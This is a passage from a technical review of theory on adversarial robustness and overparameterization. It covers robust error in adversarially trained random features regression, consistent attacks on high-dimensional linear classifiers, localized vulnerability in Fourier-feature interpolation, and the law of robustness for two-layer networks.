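‖x‖ = min over τ > 0 of { τ/2 + ‖x‖²/(2τ) }

turns each length into a sum over coordinates at the cost of one more scalar. Using it twice adds τ_g and τ_q, which makes five scalars in all: α, β, γ, τ_g and τ_q.

Several of these steps exchange a minimum and a maximum, but the two-vector problem lacks the convex-concave structure that would normally justify this. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the exchange becomes valid for a general class of regression problems as the dimensions grow. Hassani and Javanmard rely on a similar argument, which uses the convexity of the original training problem. Unlike in adversarially trained linear regression with independent features, they must also account for random features that are correlated through Σ and a sensitivity that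 is not simply the length of θ.

### The formula and its scalars

For fixed values of the five scalars, the objective converges to a deterministic function as N, n and d grow. Because the objective is convex in α and τ_g and concave in the other three, its saddle point converges too. This is Hassani and Javanmard's Theorem 4.2.

The limiting objective has one part that describes fitting the data and another that describes the random first layer. The data part is the average cost of fitting a single example. Let ρ = τ_g/β, and let x be a Gaussian variable with variance M², which is the distribution of a residual on a fresh test example. The residual v on a training example is the one that minimizes

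(v − x)²/(2ρ) + (|v| + εs)²/2.

The same trade-off appears in Hu and Lu's leave-one-out argument. A larger ρ lowers the penalty for moving the residual away from x.

The solution sets the residual to zero if |x| is at most ρεs. Otherwise, it moves the residual toward zero by ρεs and then divides the result by 1 + ρ. In this two-vector description, adversarial training fits some of the noisy labels exactly and only partly fits the rest. With M = 0.9, s = 0.8, ε = 1 and, for illustration, ρ = 1, the threshold is 0.8. About 63 percent of the training residuals would be zero, and a residual of 2 would shrink to 0.6.

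The first-layer part of the objective contains the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, again through the Marchenko-Pastur law, and determines which combinations of distance from θ₀ and sensitivity are possible at a given N/d. The perturbation budget appears only in the data part, the label noise only through σ², and n/d only as a multiplier of βτ_g/2, which sets how much the data count.

Hassani and Javanmard prove that the saddle point has a unique α* and a unique ratio ρ* = τ_g*/β*. Let ν* be the threshold for an exact fit divided by M. Since the threshold is ρ*εs, the ratio εs/M equals ν*/ρ*. The robust error of the trained model converges to

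(α*² + σ²) · [1 + 2√(2/π)·(ν*/ρ*) + (ν*/ρ*)²].

This is the earlier formula for given weights with M² = α*² + σ² factored out. The quantity α*² is the standard error above the floor, which results from learning from finite data with an adversarial loss. The bracket is the factor by which the attack multiplies the standard error. For the model with M = 0.9 and s = 0.8, the bracket at ε = 1 is about 3.2. The bracket equals 1 when ν* = 0, meaning that training returned the zero model. This can happen at a positive ε because the term εs in the loss has a kink at θ = 0, which can keep the weights at zero.

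The limit is exact, with no unknown constants and no parameters to fit to simulations. The saddle point has no closed form, so Hassani and Javanmard find it numerically by gradient descent on the five scalars. They note that one could also solve the equations for a stationary point. Each combination of N/d, n/d, τ² and ε needs its own solution. The theorem assumes ε > 0, so for the case without an adversary they use a very small ε and recover Mei and Montanari's double descent curve.

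Hassani and Javanmard solved for the saddle point numerically at many widths, plotted the results, and concluded that extra neurons can do harm. Because the solution is numerical, the theorem does not establish whether robust error rises or falls with N.

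## How robust regression error changes as the network widens

Hassani and Javanmard plotted robust error against N/n. Their curves show double descent when the adversary is very weak. With a stronger adversary, the error still falls a second time, but it either rises again afterward or ends above the error of a model that always predicts zero.

In their gradient descent check at d = 100 and n = 300, they set τ² = 0.5 and used budgets ε from nearly 0 to 2. They report averaging over 100 trials in one place and 20 in another. They concluded that overparameterization worsens robust error at ε = 1 and ε = 2.

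### The shapes of the curves

The theoretical curves cover a wider range of settings:

| n/d | Noise τ² | Budget ε | Robust error as N/n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | up to 0.5 | lowest at a finite N/n above 1, then rises |
| 3 | 0.5 | up to 0.05 | lowest at a finite N/n above 1, then rises |
| 3 | all three levels plotted | 1 or more | rises, peaks beyond N/n = 1, then falls, but stays above 1 + τ² |
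| 100 and 1,000 | one of the levels plotted | 0.1 | rises over the whole range |
| 10 or more | another level | 0.1 | lowest at an N/n below 1 |

The value 1 + τ² is the robust error of a model that always predicts zero. At ε = 1, Hassani and Javanmard found the same pattern at every n/d they tried, with the error rising to a peak and then falling only partway. The peak is at N/n = 1 without an adversary and moves to larger N/n as ε grows.

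The rise "over the whole range" cannot start at zero width, where the model outputs zero and its error is 1 + τ². The error first falls, at widths of a few times d. When n/d = 1,000, these widths lie at the far left of the plot, because even N/n = 0.1 means that N is 100 times d.

The Gaussian model explains most of these shapes.

### Fit against sensitivity

Extra neurons help by lowering the floor σ², which for wide models exceeds the label noise by about 0.36·d/N. Near N = n, the possible gain depends on n/d. At n/d = 3, a model with N = n has only three neurons per input dimension and its floor is 0.145 above the noise, so more neurons can still help. At n/d = 100, the floor at N = n is only about 0.004 above the noise. This is why the best width moves below N/n = 1 when n/d is large.

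The harm comes from fitting a finite sample. Because the target is linear, the neurons' nonlinear remainders don't help represent it, and training uses them to fit label noise, which makes the model more sensitive. For each unit of variance the remainders add to the output, they add about 2.75 to the squared sensitivity (0.25/0.091).

When τ² = 0.5 and n/d is very large, ordinary least squares with N/n = 0.5 has a standard error of 1 and a squared sensitivity of about 2.4. Under an attack with ε = 0.1, its robust error is about 1.27, compared with 0.62 for the true coefficients. Adversarial training reduces this overfitting because it penalizes sensitivity directly, but it still trains on only n examples.

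### Very wide models memorize

When N is much larger than n, the trained model becomes very insensitive to input perturbations because it captures less of the signal. Robust error is then high because of this lost signal, not because of sensitivity.

Consider weights that make no use of the linear part, so that Wᵀθ = 0, and fit every training label with the remainders alone. The shortest such θ has a squared sensitivity of about

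2.75·(1 + τ²)·n/(N − n − d),

which goes to zero as N grows. The resulting function stays near yᵢ throughout the ball of radius ε around xᵢ, then returns to about zero long before it reaches another training input, which is typically √(2d) away. In high dimensions there is so much room between the inputs that a very gentle slope is enough.

The memorizing weights fit the training labels exactly, so their training loss is ε²/2 times their squared sensitivity. Any weights with sensitivity s have a loss of at least ε²s²/2. Adversarial training minimizes this loss, so the trained weights cannot be more sensitive than the memorizing ones. With n/d = 3, τ² = 0.5 and N/n = 100, the trained weights have a sensitivity of at most about 0.2. The variance of the model's output on a fresh input is no larger than the squared sensitivity, so it is at most about 0.04 here, while the labels have a variance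 of 1.5. As N/n goes to infinity, the output on fresh inputs tends to zero and the robust error tends to 1 + τ² for every positive ε.

Ordinary training avoids this problem. When ε is exactly zero and N exceeds n, it finds the smallest-norm weights that fit the data perfectly. Recovering β adds about 4d/N to ‖θ‖², whereas memorizing the signal's contribution to the labels adds about 11n/N. Both terms shrink at the same rate, so when n is above roughly 0.36d, recovering β adds less at every width. When ε is positive, the choice depends on sensitivity instead. Recovering β then gives a squared sensitivity of 1 at any width, while memorizing gives about 2.75n/N, so a wide enough model memorizes. This happens however small ε is, which fits Hassani and Javanmard's finding of a finite best width at budgets of 0.05 and below. A curve computed with a tiny ε can therefore track Mei and Montanari's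 double descent curve only over a limited range of widths.

In practice the model does some of both. The mixture has a simple form when the labels contain no noise, n/d is very large, and ε is small enough that training fits nearly every label exactly. With r = N/n above 1, the linear part of the model is aβ, where

a = 2.75/(r + 1.75).

The squared sensitivity also equals a, and the standard error is r(r − 1)/(r + 1.75)². At ε = 0.1 this gives the following values.

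| N/n | Share a of the signal learned | Standard error | Sensitivity | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

Sensitivity falls steadily down the table while robust error rises from 0.01 to almost 1. Training without an adversary would recover β at all of these widths, with a robust error of 0.01. In this setting, adversarial training gives a wide model a much higher robust error than ordinary training does, because the model's errors are already large before the attack.

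### Strong attacks and the zero model

At ε = 1 and above, the curves start at 1 + τ² because training returns the zero model itself. Whether it does so depends on the slope of the training loss at θ = 0. A small step away from zero improves the fit in proportion to the correlation between the labels and the features, and it raises the attack term in proportion to ε. Training stays at zero if no direction is worth the price. In the Gaussian model, this is the case when

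ε² ≥ (π/2)·[ q/(1 + τ²) + (0.36·N + 0.64·q·d)/n ],

where q = 1 − ½(√(ψ₁² + 4) − ψ₁), with ψ₁ = N/d, and q rises from 0 to 1 with width. The term q/(1 + τ²) comes from the true relation between features and labels. The term divided by n comes from chance correlations in the sample, and it grows without limit as neurons are added.

With n/d = 3 and τ² = 0.5, training stops returning the zero model at N/n ≈ 0.5 when ε = 1, but not until N/n ≈ 4.8 when ε = 2. Under a stronger attack, the network needs more neurons before fitting the labels works better than predicting zero, which helps explain why the peak moves to the right.

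With unlimited data, the chance correlations disappear, and the condition then determines when the zero model is the best available. For ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, it is the best until N/d reaches about 22, or N/n ≈ 7.4 when n/d = 3. Between N/n ≈ 0.5 and 7.4, training therefore moves away from the best possible model because of patterns that exist only in the sample. Even at infinite width, the best weights would lower the robust error only from 1.5 to about 1.499. For ε above about 1.25, no weights beat the zero model at any width or noise level.

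Adversarial training does worse than the zero model at every width, which Hassani and Javanmard call somewhat surprising. It is less surprising given that a perfect learner at these budgets would output zero or something close to it. That left little to gain, and any fitting of the sample is likely to do harm.

After the peak, the robust error falls because the memorizing model's output shrinks back toward zero. At large widths, its standard error is below 1 + τ², the error of a model that always outputs zero, by an amount of order n/N. The attack adds a larger amount, of order ε·√(n/N), so the robust error approaches 1 + τ² from above.

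### The best attainable error does not rise

A wider network contains the narrower ones, so the lowest robust error that any output weights can achieve cannot rise with the width N. This holds for every target, input distribution and type of attack. It also holds for the limiting curves, even though Hassani and Javanmard draw a new first layer at each width, because the limits do not depend on the draw.

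The harm therefore comes from training on n examples, and a wide network's robust error after training can be far above the best it could attain. Without label noise, and for any ε below about 0.80, the best weights at infinite width recover β exactly and have a robust error of ε². At ε = 0.5, this error is 0.25, while the trained model's error tends to 1. At ε = 1, the best attainable error is about 0.90.

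Linear regression shows the same dependence on data. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training approaches the best attainable tradeoff between standard and robust error as the number of examples per parameter grows. The harm from overparameterization therefore depends on the number of neurons N relative to the number of training examples n. For example, 10,000 neurons can harm robust generalization in a model trained on 1,000 examples but may be harmless with 1,000,000.

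### What width does with unlimited data

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) studies random features regression in the limit of infinite data, with d fixed. Its adversary shifts the whole distribution of test inputs by a 2-Wasserstein distance of at most ε, which for this adversary is the root mean square length of the changes. The adversary can therefore move inputs further where an attack does the most damage, and it is at least as strong as one that can move each input by up to ε.

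For small ε, they approximated the robust error by the standard error plus

2ε·√( E[ (squared residual) × (squared gradient length) ] ).

They then minimized the robust error plus λ times the standard error for many values of λ. This traces the Pareto front, the set of models for which neither error can fall without the other rising.

The target in their experiment was a random quadratic function of inputs on a sphere in d = 10 dimensions, with label noise of variance 4. They used widths of 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, a budget of 0.2, and 15 draws of the first layer at each width. They used 500,000 samples in place of infinite data, so N/n was at most 0.002. Both errors fell as the network widened, but the tradeoff between them remained and the Pareto front did not get shorter.

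The containment argument predicts that both errors fall, so this result is mainly a check that no other effect is involved. The tradeoff between the errors is more informative, since it remains even though more neurons and unlimited data reduce both. The experiment is small, though, and its first-order approximation would not be reliable at budgets like ε = 1.

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, also assumed infinite data, but with N growing in proportion to d and a noiseless quadratic target. They measured robustness by the model's sensitivity and found tradeoffs in which robustness can only get worse as test error improves. For random features, they attribute this to a mismatch between the target and the distribution of the random weights. Because the setting has no label noise and unlimited data, part of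 the tradeoff between fit and sensitivity must arise without overfitting. This is consistent with the containment argument, which concerns robust error, because robust error can fall with width even as sensitivity rises if the fit improves enough.

### Training with a penalty

Hassani and Javanmard's curves describe training without regularization. At least one of their conclusions, that adversarial training has higher robust error than the zero model, depends on this. With a ridge penalty λ‖θ‖² added to the robust training loss, the weights shrink to zero as λ grows, so a learner who chose λ to minimize robust error would never do worse than the zero model's error of 1 + τ².

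It is less clear whether a well-chosen penalty would also stop robust error from rising with width. The containment argument does not show that it would, because ridge shrinks all the weights together and cannot switch off the extra neurons. There appears to be no published result on the robust error of adversarially trained random features regression with a tuned penalty.

The closest results suggest that tuning the ridge penalty would help. Mei and Montanari showed that, without an adversary, the standard error of random features regression falls steadily with width when the penalty is tuned. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves a related result for linear regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs. With the best ridge penalty, which in that model is the same for every sample size, more data never increases the expected test error, even at finite n and d. Donhauser,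 Țifrea and colleagues proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that a ridge penalty can lower robust error in linear models.

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) derives exact errors for linear classifiers trained adversarially with a regularization penalty. The researchers concluded that regularization matters more in adversarial than in ordinary training, and that when data are scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as perturbations grow. But formulas for linear classifiers cannot isolate the effect of width.

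The regression problem is easy to work out when n/d is very large and N/n is fixed. Recovering β then requires a ‖θ‖² of only about 4d/N, which is close to zero, so a ridge penalty barely affects the linear part. Memorizing labels requires a much larger ‖θ‖², so a strong enough penalty prevents it. The learner then only has to choose how much of β to use, and it has enough data per input dimension to choose almost perfectly. The robust error therefore equals the best attainable value at infinite width, whatever N/n is. For the noiseless example with ε = 0.1, it would be 0.01 in every row of the table instead of rising toward 1.

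With abundant data per dimension, a penalty completely removes the harm from width. At n/d = 3 it cannot work as well, because the data no longer determine the direction of β, and the penalized error might still rise with N over some range. Solving this case would require adding the penalty to Hassani and Javanmard's scalar problem, which looks feasible because their proof already includes a ridge term.

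Stopping training early often has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* shows that, under idealized conditions, adversarial training can reach the optimal robust test error if the network's weights stay close to their starting values. This is further evidence that the harm in the regression model comes from fully minimizing the robust training loss.

### Assumptions behind the curves

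Hassani and Javanmard use the same budget ε for training and testing, but a learner can train with a different one, which can greatly reduce the robust error. In the noiseless example at N/n = 5, with a test budget of 0.1, training with ε = 0.1 gives a robust error of 0.51, while training with ε = 0 gives 0.01. A large enough training budget returns the zero model, so tuning the training budget would also have kept the error at or below 1 + τ².

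Because the target is linear, the neurons' remainders do not help predict it. This would largely remain true for a nonlinear target in the proportional limit, where the target's nonlinear part acts like noise. With n of order d² or more, the network could use the remainders to learn part of a quadratic target, so extra neurons would have a benefit that is absent when the target is linear.

Isotropic Gaussian training inputs are nearly orthogonal and far apart compared with ε, which makes their labels easy to memorize. The memorized labels don't help at test time because a new input is also far from every training input. Natural images, by contrast, have near neighbors and vary mostly along a limited number of directions. A function that outputs each training image's label throughout a ball around that image might therefore be right about many test images, but it would need steeper slopes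 wherever images with different labels are close together.

Because the attack is limited in Euclidean norm, the attack term depends on the length of the gradient. If the adversary could instead change every coordinate by a fixed amount, the term would depend on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The attack term from recovering β would then depend on how many of β's coordinates are large, and none of the thresholds above would apply. The best regularization would probably change too. For linear classifiers, Vilucchio and colleagues found benefits in regularizing with the norm dual to the one that limits the perturbation, which for Euclidean attacks is the Euclidean norm itself.

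## Extra features in robust classification

A classifier is accurate as long as its output has the right sign, even if the size of the output is badly wrong. The first exact results on robust classification were for linear classifiers. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) and Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2023) derived the limiting robust error of adversarially trained linear classifiers when the labels depend on the same coordinates that the classifier sees. In their work on regularization, Vilucchio and colleagues showed that three numbers determine this error: the alignment between the trained and true weights, the length of the trained weights, and the size of the trained weights in the norm relevant to the adversary.

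For Euclidean attacks of a given length and noiseless labels, the alignment alone determines the robust error. Let x have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let the label be the sign of w∗·x, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the trained weights and w∗. The standard error (here the share of inputs misclassified) is arccos(c)/π. An attack of length ε can shift the classifier's score by up to ε times the length of the weights. The score's standard deviation also equals that length, so the length cancels and the robust error depends only on c and ε. Both errors fall as c rises, so at a given ε, a classifier with a lower standard error also has a lower robust error.

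As in linear regression, a drawback of this setting is that adding a parameter means adding an input coordinate. Robust error itself is also a problem, because it can be lower for a constant classifier than for the true weights w∗. At ε = 1, w∗ has a robust error of 0.68, since an adversary can push 68 percent of inputs across the true boundary, while a classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 0.5.

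### Attacks that leave the true answer alone

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification*, separate attacks that expose a mistake in the model from attacks that change the right answer. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves the true score w∗·x exactly as it was. For a linear rule, this means that the perturbation must be orthogonal to w∗. They then compare three quantities:

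- The robust error is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the model's answer differ from the original label.
- The consistent robust error is the same probability when the adversary may only use perturbations that leave the true score unchanged.
- The consistent boundary error counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before such a perturbation and incorrectly after it.

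An input counts toward the consistent robust error if the model already gets it wrong, or if the model gets it right and a consistent attack can change that. These cases do not overlap, so

consistent robust error = standard error + consistent boundary error.

The sum can therefore fall while the boundary error, the part that attacks cause, rises. Boundary error can mislead as a measure of vulnerability because it counts only correct answers that an adversary can overturn. A more accurate model has more correct answers to overturn, and a model that is wrong about everything has a boundary error of zero.

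A perturbation orthogonal to w∗ acts only on the component of the trained weights orthogonal to w∗, whose length is √(1 − c²) times that of the full weights. A consistent Euclidean attack with budget ε therefore does as much damage as an unrestricted one with budget ε√(1 − c²). At c = 0.8, the restriction reduces a budget of 1 to 0.6. At c = 1, no consistent attack has any effect, so the true weights have zero error.

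If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, robustness also depends on which directions contain the misaligned weight. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two classifiers with the same alignment and the same amount of weight orthogonal to w∗, one with that weight in directions where the inputs vary a lot and the other in directions where they vary little. The second classifier is easier to attack, because its orthogonal weight hardly affects its scores on ordinary inputs but an adversary can still exploit it.

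### Hidden inputs and observed features

To study the effect of extra parameters, Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model that Hastie and co-authors had used for regression. Each example has a hidden vector z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is the sign of w∗·z. The learner sees only p features,

x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix and u is independent Gaussian noise. The number of features p takes the place of the width N, and the learner trains one weight per feature. In their main version, with p at least d, the first d features are √(p/d)·zᵢ + uᵢ and the other p − d are noise alone. The same behavior occurs when F is a random Gaussian matrix.

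The features have the same form as the Gaussian substitute for a random features model, with F in place of ½W. As in that model, adding features helps the learner recover the hidden input. The signal in each informative feature has p/d times the variance of the noise, so the lowest possible standard error is arctan(√(d/p))/π, which is 25 percent at p = d and about 10 percent at p = 10d.

The learner minimizes a logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), plus a ridge penalty λ‖θ‖², where the margin is the label times the score θ·x. During training, an adversary perturbs the features x within a budget r, which lowers every margin by r times a norm of θ. Vilucchio and colleagues tune r and λ together for each setting. At test time, the adversary instead adds a perturbation δ to the hidden vector z, which changes the features by Fδ but does not change the noise u.

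As in the regression problem, the convex Gaussian min-max theorem reduces training to equations in a few scalars. A separate calculation by the replica method, a nonrigorous technique from statistical physics, gives the same equations. The scalars that matter most are

- m = w∗·Fᵀθ, the alignment of the score with the true one,
- ‖Fᵀθ‖², the squared sensitivity of the score to z,
- ‖θ‖², the variance that the feature noise adds to the score,
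- the norm of θ that sets the price of the training attack.

The remaining scalars describe how strongly the fit responds to single examples and act as multipliers linking the other scalars. The score has variance Q = ‖Fᵀθ‖² + ‖θ‖², so its correlation with the true score is c = m/√Q and the standard error is again arccos(c)/π. An unrestricted Euclidean attack shifts the score by ε‖Fᵀθ‖, and a consistent one shifts it by ε√(‖Fᵀθ‖² − m²). Whether the answer changes depends on the size of this shift relative to √Q.

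When p exceeds d, the model has p − d spare directions, which are combinations of weights that respond to noise but not to z. Weight in these directions increases Q but not ‖Fᵀθ‖, so it spreads the scores further from zero without making them easier to shift. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that a classifier can become harder to attack in this way, and they relate this to known conditions under which a model can fit noise harmlessly. But the same weight adds noise to the score, which lowers c.

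### How the errors change with the number of features

Vilucchio and colleagues solved the equations over a range of p/n and checked the solutions against simulations with d = 500. Robust error rises mildly with p/n and is nearly flat at the upper end. The consistent boundary error also rises, while the consistent robust error falls, faster when n/d is larger. By the identity above, standard error must fall by more than the boundary error rises. More training data lowers all three of their metrics, but the curves for different values of d/p cross, so no single number of features is best for every amount of data.

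When the ridge penalty is very heavy, the solution is simple enough to show where these trends come from. The trained weights point in the direction of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the training examples weighted by their labels. A Euclidean training attack changes only the length of these weights, which doesn't affect the classifier's predictions unless the attack is strong enough to make the weights zero. With n/d = 2 and ε = 1, the errors are as follows.

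| p/n | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.571 | 0.659 |
| 5 | 0.259 | 0.292 | 0.551 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.239 | 0.308 | 0.547 | 0.697 |
| ∞ | 0.231 | 0.314 | 0.545 | 0.701 |

All the trends match those of the tuned classifier. Slightly more than half of the rise in boundary error comes from the growing number of correct answers. The classifier also becomes less robust, as the share of correctly classified inputs that a consistent attack can overturn rises from 37 to 41 percent. With more features, noise makes up less of the score's variance, so the same attack shifts the score more relative to its typical size.

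Consistent robust error falls less reliably as features are added. At ε = 2 with the same amount of data, the heavily penalized classifier's consistent robust error rises from 0.79 at p/n = 1 to 0.82 in the limit. When data are scarce (n/d = 0.25), it also rises at ε = 1, from 0.70 at p = d to 0.75. Extra features reduce consistent robust error only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the larger shifts, which requires enough data and a weak enough attack.

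Vilucchio and colleagues analyze the limit in which p/n goes to infinity while n/d stays fixed. Under Euclidean attacks, both consistent metrics eventually reverse direction (Proposition 4.11). The consistent robust error rises toward Φ(ε), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the consistent boundary error falls toward Φ(ε) − ½. At ε = 1 these limits are 0.84 and 0.34. At ε = 0 the first formula gives a standard error of ½, so the classifier would do no better than chance.

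This is hard to reconcile with the model's definition. The heavily penalized classifier has a standard error of 0.23 in the same limit. Weaker penalties should not lead to guessing either, because training depends on the examples only through their inner products. For very large p, these become (after rescaling) the inner products of the hidden vectors, plus a constant for each example with itself, so the learner is in effect training on z directly with some extra regularization. In the proof of the proposition, the alignment m/√Q shrinks in proportion to √(d/p), whereas in the heavily penalized case it grows with p. A missing factor in one of the scalar equations could explain the difference. The reversal is probably best treated as unsettled, but the trends over the plotted range do not depend on it.

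### Checks with trained networks and images

In an appendix, Vilucchio and colleagues replace the linear classifier with a two-layer ReLU network and train both layers non-adversarially. They keep the data model, with d = 1,000, and increase p from 1,000 to 16,000 at n/d = 2, 3 and 4. The attacks have length 0.05 when z is scaled to length one, equivalent to a budget of about 1.6 when z has length √d. Averaged over ten runs, robust error and consistent boundary error rise with p/n while consistent robust error falls, as in the linear model.

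The experiment shows that the pattern does not require a linear classifier, but it provides little evidence about the effect of width. The network always has 256 hidden neurons, and only the number of input features changes. Even at p = 1,000, it has over 250,000 weights for at most 4,000 examples, so it is already heavily overparameterized. The inputs also become much more informative as p grows. The lowest standard error any classifier could reach drops from 25 percent at p = 1,000 to 8 percent at p = 16,000. Much of the improvement in consistent robust error may therefore come from more informative inputs.

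They also ran tests on images of zeros and ones from MNIST, and of sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. They turned each image into 784 random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random projections of the pixels), which served as the hidden vector z. They trained a linear classifier on these features and used its predictions as the "true" labels. The learner received x = Fz + u, as before. The consistent boundary error rose with the number of features on both datasets. The consistent robust error rose or fell depending on n/d, which agrees with the heavily penalized case. They fixed the penalty at λ = 0.01 and the training budget at r = 1, so tuning cannot account for the result.

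In the image tests, the adversary perturbs the Fourier features rather than the pixels. The "true" score is also a linear function of those features, which makes it possible to define a consistent attack. For a photograph, nobody has a formula for the true score, so researchers usually assume that a small enough perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged.

### What real neurons add

The latent model keeps the feature noise u fixed when an adversary perturbs z, but in a random features network the nonlinear remainders of ReLU neurons change with the input. This is why Hassani and Javanmard solved the attack first. Weights with Wᵀθ = 0 correspond to the spare directions. These weights add nothing to the sensitivity in the latent model, but in a ReLU network they add more to the squared sensitivity than to the output's variance.

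The heavily penalized classifier shows how much this can matter. With ReLU features, n/d = 2, ε = 1 and no adversarial training, its robust error in the proportional limit is about 0.77 at N = n and falls to 0.70 as the network widens. Without the slopes of the remainders, the error would be about 0.71 at N = n and would hardly change with width. In the latent model, it rises from 0.66 to 0.70. The noise-like part of the score shrinks with width in all of these calculations, but that part is harmless in the latent model and is the easiest part to attack in the ReLU network. The mild rise in robust error that Vilucchio and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to a ReLU random features classifier.

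Their appendices do not test this. The trained networks take x as input, but the adversary still acts on z with u held fixed, as it does in the image tests. Another check drops the noise and uses x = Fz with a random F. The spare directions then have no effect on the score, so this check cannot reveal the problem either.

The regression results differ in other ways too. In the latent model, the training attack acts on the features, so weight in the spare directions raises the training loss even though the test attack cannot exploit that weight. When the penalty and training budget are tuned, the learner gains nothing from memorizing its training labels, which very wide regression models do, and its standard error falls as features are added. Shrinking a classifier's weights does not make it more robust, as it can for a regression model, because the sign of the score stays the same.

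Restricting the adversary to consistent attacks would remove only some of the harm in regression. At ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, this restriction would lower the robust error of the true coefficients β from 2.63 to 0.5, the noise variance. The high errors at large budgets therefore come partly from attacks that change the right answer. But in the noiseless example with ε = 0.1, nearly all of a very wide model's robust error is standard error, which would remain under any definition of the attack.

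### Classifiers that fail next to their training points

In the high-dimensional models so far, a test input is far from every training input. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) studies the opposite case, where inputs are single numbers between −1 and 1. The n training points are evenly spaced, the true label is +1 everywhere, and there is no label noise. The learner fits the labels with B features, which are a constant and sines and cosines of increasing frequency, and B is much larger than n. An adversary can change the input but not the features directly. Training is ordinary interpolation with the smallest weighted norm, in which the constant feature has weight Λ and the others have a weight of about 1. Using a feature with a higher weight adds less to the norm.

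The constant function fits the data perfectly and no attack can change its answer. But about B/(2n) of the cosines also take the same value at every training point, and the data cannot distinguish them from the constant. (Signal processing calls such lookalikes aliases.) The interpolator divides the labels between the constant and its aliases, and the constant's share is roughly

s = Λ/(Λ + B/n).

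The aliases add up to a tall, narrow spike at each training point and nearly cancel elsewhere. Just beside each spike, their sum dips below zero by about a fifth of the spike's height. The learned function is therefore a low plateau of height s, with a spike up to 1 at each training point and a dip on either side. When s is below about one sixth, the function falls below zero in these dips, and the classifier gives the wrong answer there.

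Narang and colleagues proved what happens as n grows and B and Λ scale as powers of n:

- If Λ is much larger than B/n, the interpolator recovers the constant, and the squared error, classification error and adversarial error (the robust error of the classifier) all go to zero.
- If Λ lies between 1 and B/n, the squared error goes to 1 and the classification error to 0, but the adversarial error goes to 1 for perturbations of length 1/n.
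- If Λ is much smaller than 1, the classifier ends up guessing.

In the middle range, the dips take up a vanishing share of the interval, so a random test point almost never lands in one. But every test point is within 1/n of a training point, so an adversary can always reach the dip beside it with a perturbation that shrinks to zero as the training set grows. Narang and colleagues call this concentration of sensitivity around the training points spatial localization.

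With training points drawn at random instead, the adversarial error approached 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The remaining test points had no training point within reach. Legendre polynomials gave similar spikes and dips when used in place of sines and cosines.

Localization also makes ordinary classification easier. If the features were statistically independent, the unwanted part of the learned function would be spread over all inputs, and the classifier would be accurate only if Λ were much larger than √(B/n). With Fourier features, Λ only has to be much larger than 1, because most of the unwanted part is where few test points fall. For Λ between 1 and √(B/n), the classifier is accurate only because its errors are concentrated next to the training points, where an adversary can find them.

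To vary the number of trained parameters separately, Narang and colleagues built N random features, each a sum of the B Fourier features with random Gaussian weights. The random layer is frozen and only the output weights are trained, although the nonlinearity comes before the random layer. With n = 40 and B = 1,600, the errors followed a double descent curve in N. Beyond the peak, more features lowered the squared, classification and adversarial errors toward those of the interpolator that uses the Fourier features directly.

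Increasing the width N improves robustness in this model, but the large-N limit can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. When Λ lies between 1 and B/n, the adversarial error at very large N goes to 1 as the training set grows. For B = n² and Λ = √n, the proof requires N to grow faster than n¹⁰ for the adversarial errors to agree in the limit. In simulations with N above n but below the number of Fourier features, attacks still succeeded, and the vulnerable points were spread across the whole interval instead of clustering around the training points.

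## How sensitive an interpolating two-layer network must be

Another line of theory seems to reach the opposite conclusion about width. It gives a lower limit on how steep a network must be to fit noisy labels. This limit falls as the width N grows, so according to this theory a network needs many neurons to be robust.

### One neuron per training example

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, measured steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Their inputs have length one and random directions, and their labels are coin flips between +1 and −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, every two-layer network with N neurons that fits n such examples has

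Lipschitz constant ≥ c√(n/N)

for some constant c > 0, whatever the weights in either layer.

About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, and at that size the bound is of order √d. The bound falls to a constant only when the number of neurons, N, is about n. Ignoring constants, a network with 100 neurons can fit 10,000 random examples in 100 dimensions, but a smooth fit takes 10,000 neurons, one for each example.

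With that many neurons, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

f(x) = Σᵢ 10yᵢ · max(xᵢ·x − 0.9, 0).

Random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each neuron is active only in a small cap around its own training input, where its output rises from 0 to yᵢ. The network's Lipschitz constant is 10 for any n up to a fixed power of d. New inputs almost never land in a cap, so the network outputs zero on nearly all of them.

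With fewer neurons, each one must fit a group of about n/N examples with the same label. Its weight vector must have an inner product of 1 with every input in the group, and the shortest such vector has length about √(n/N), so the neuron is steeper. Several of these neurons can also be active at the same point. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this construction has a Lipschitz constant of at most order n·log(d)/N. Their second conjecture is that some network has a Lipschitz constant of √(n/N) at every width between about n/d and n.

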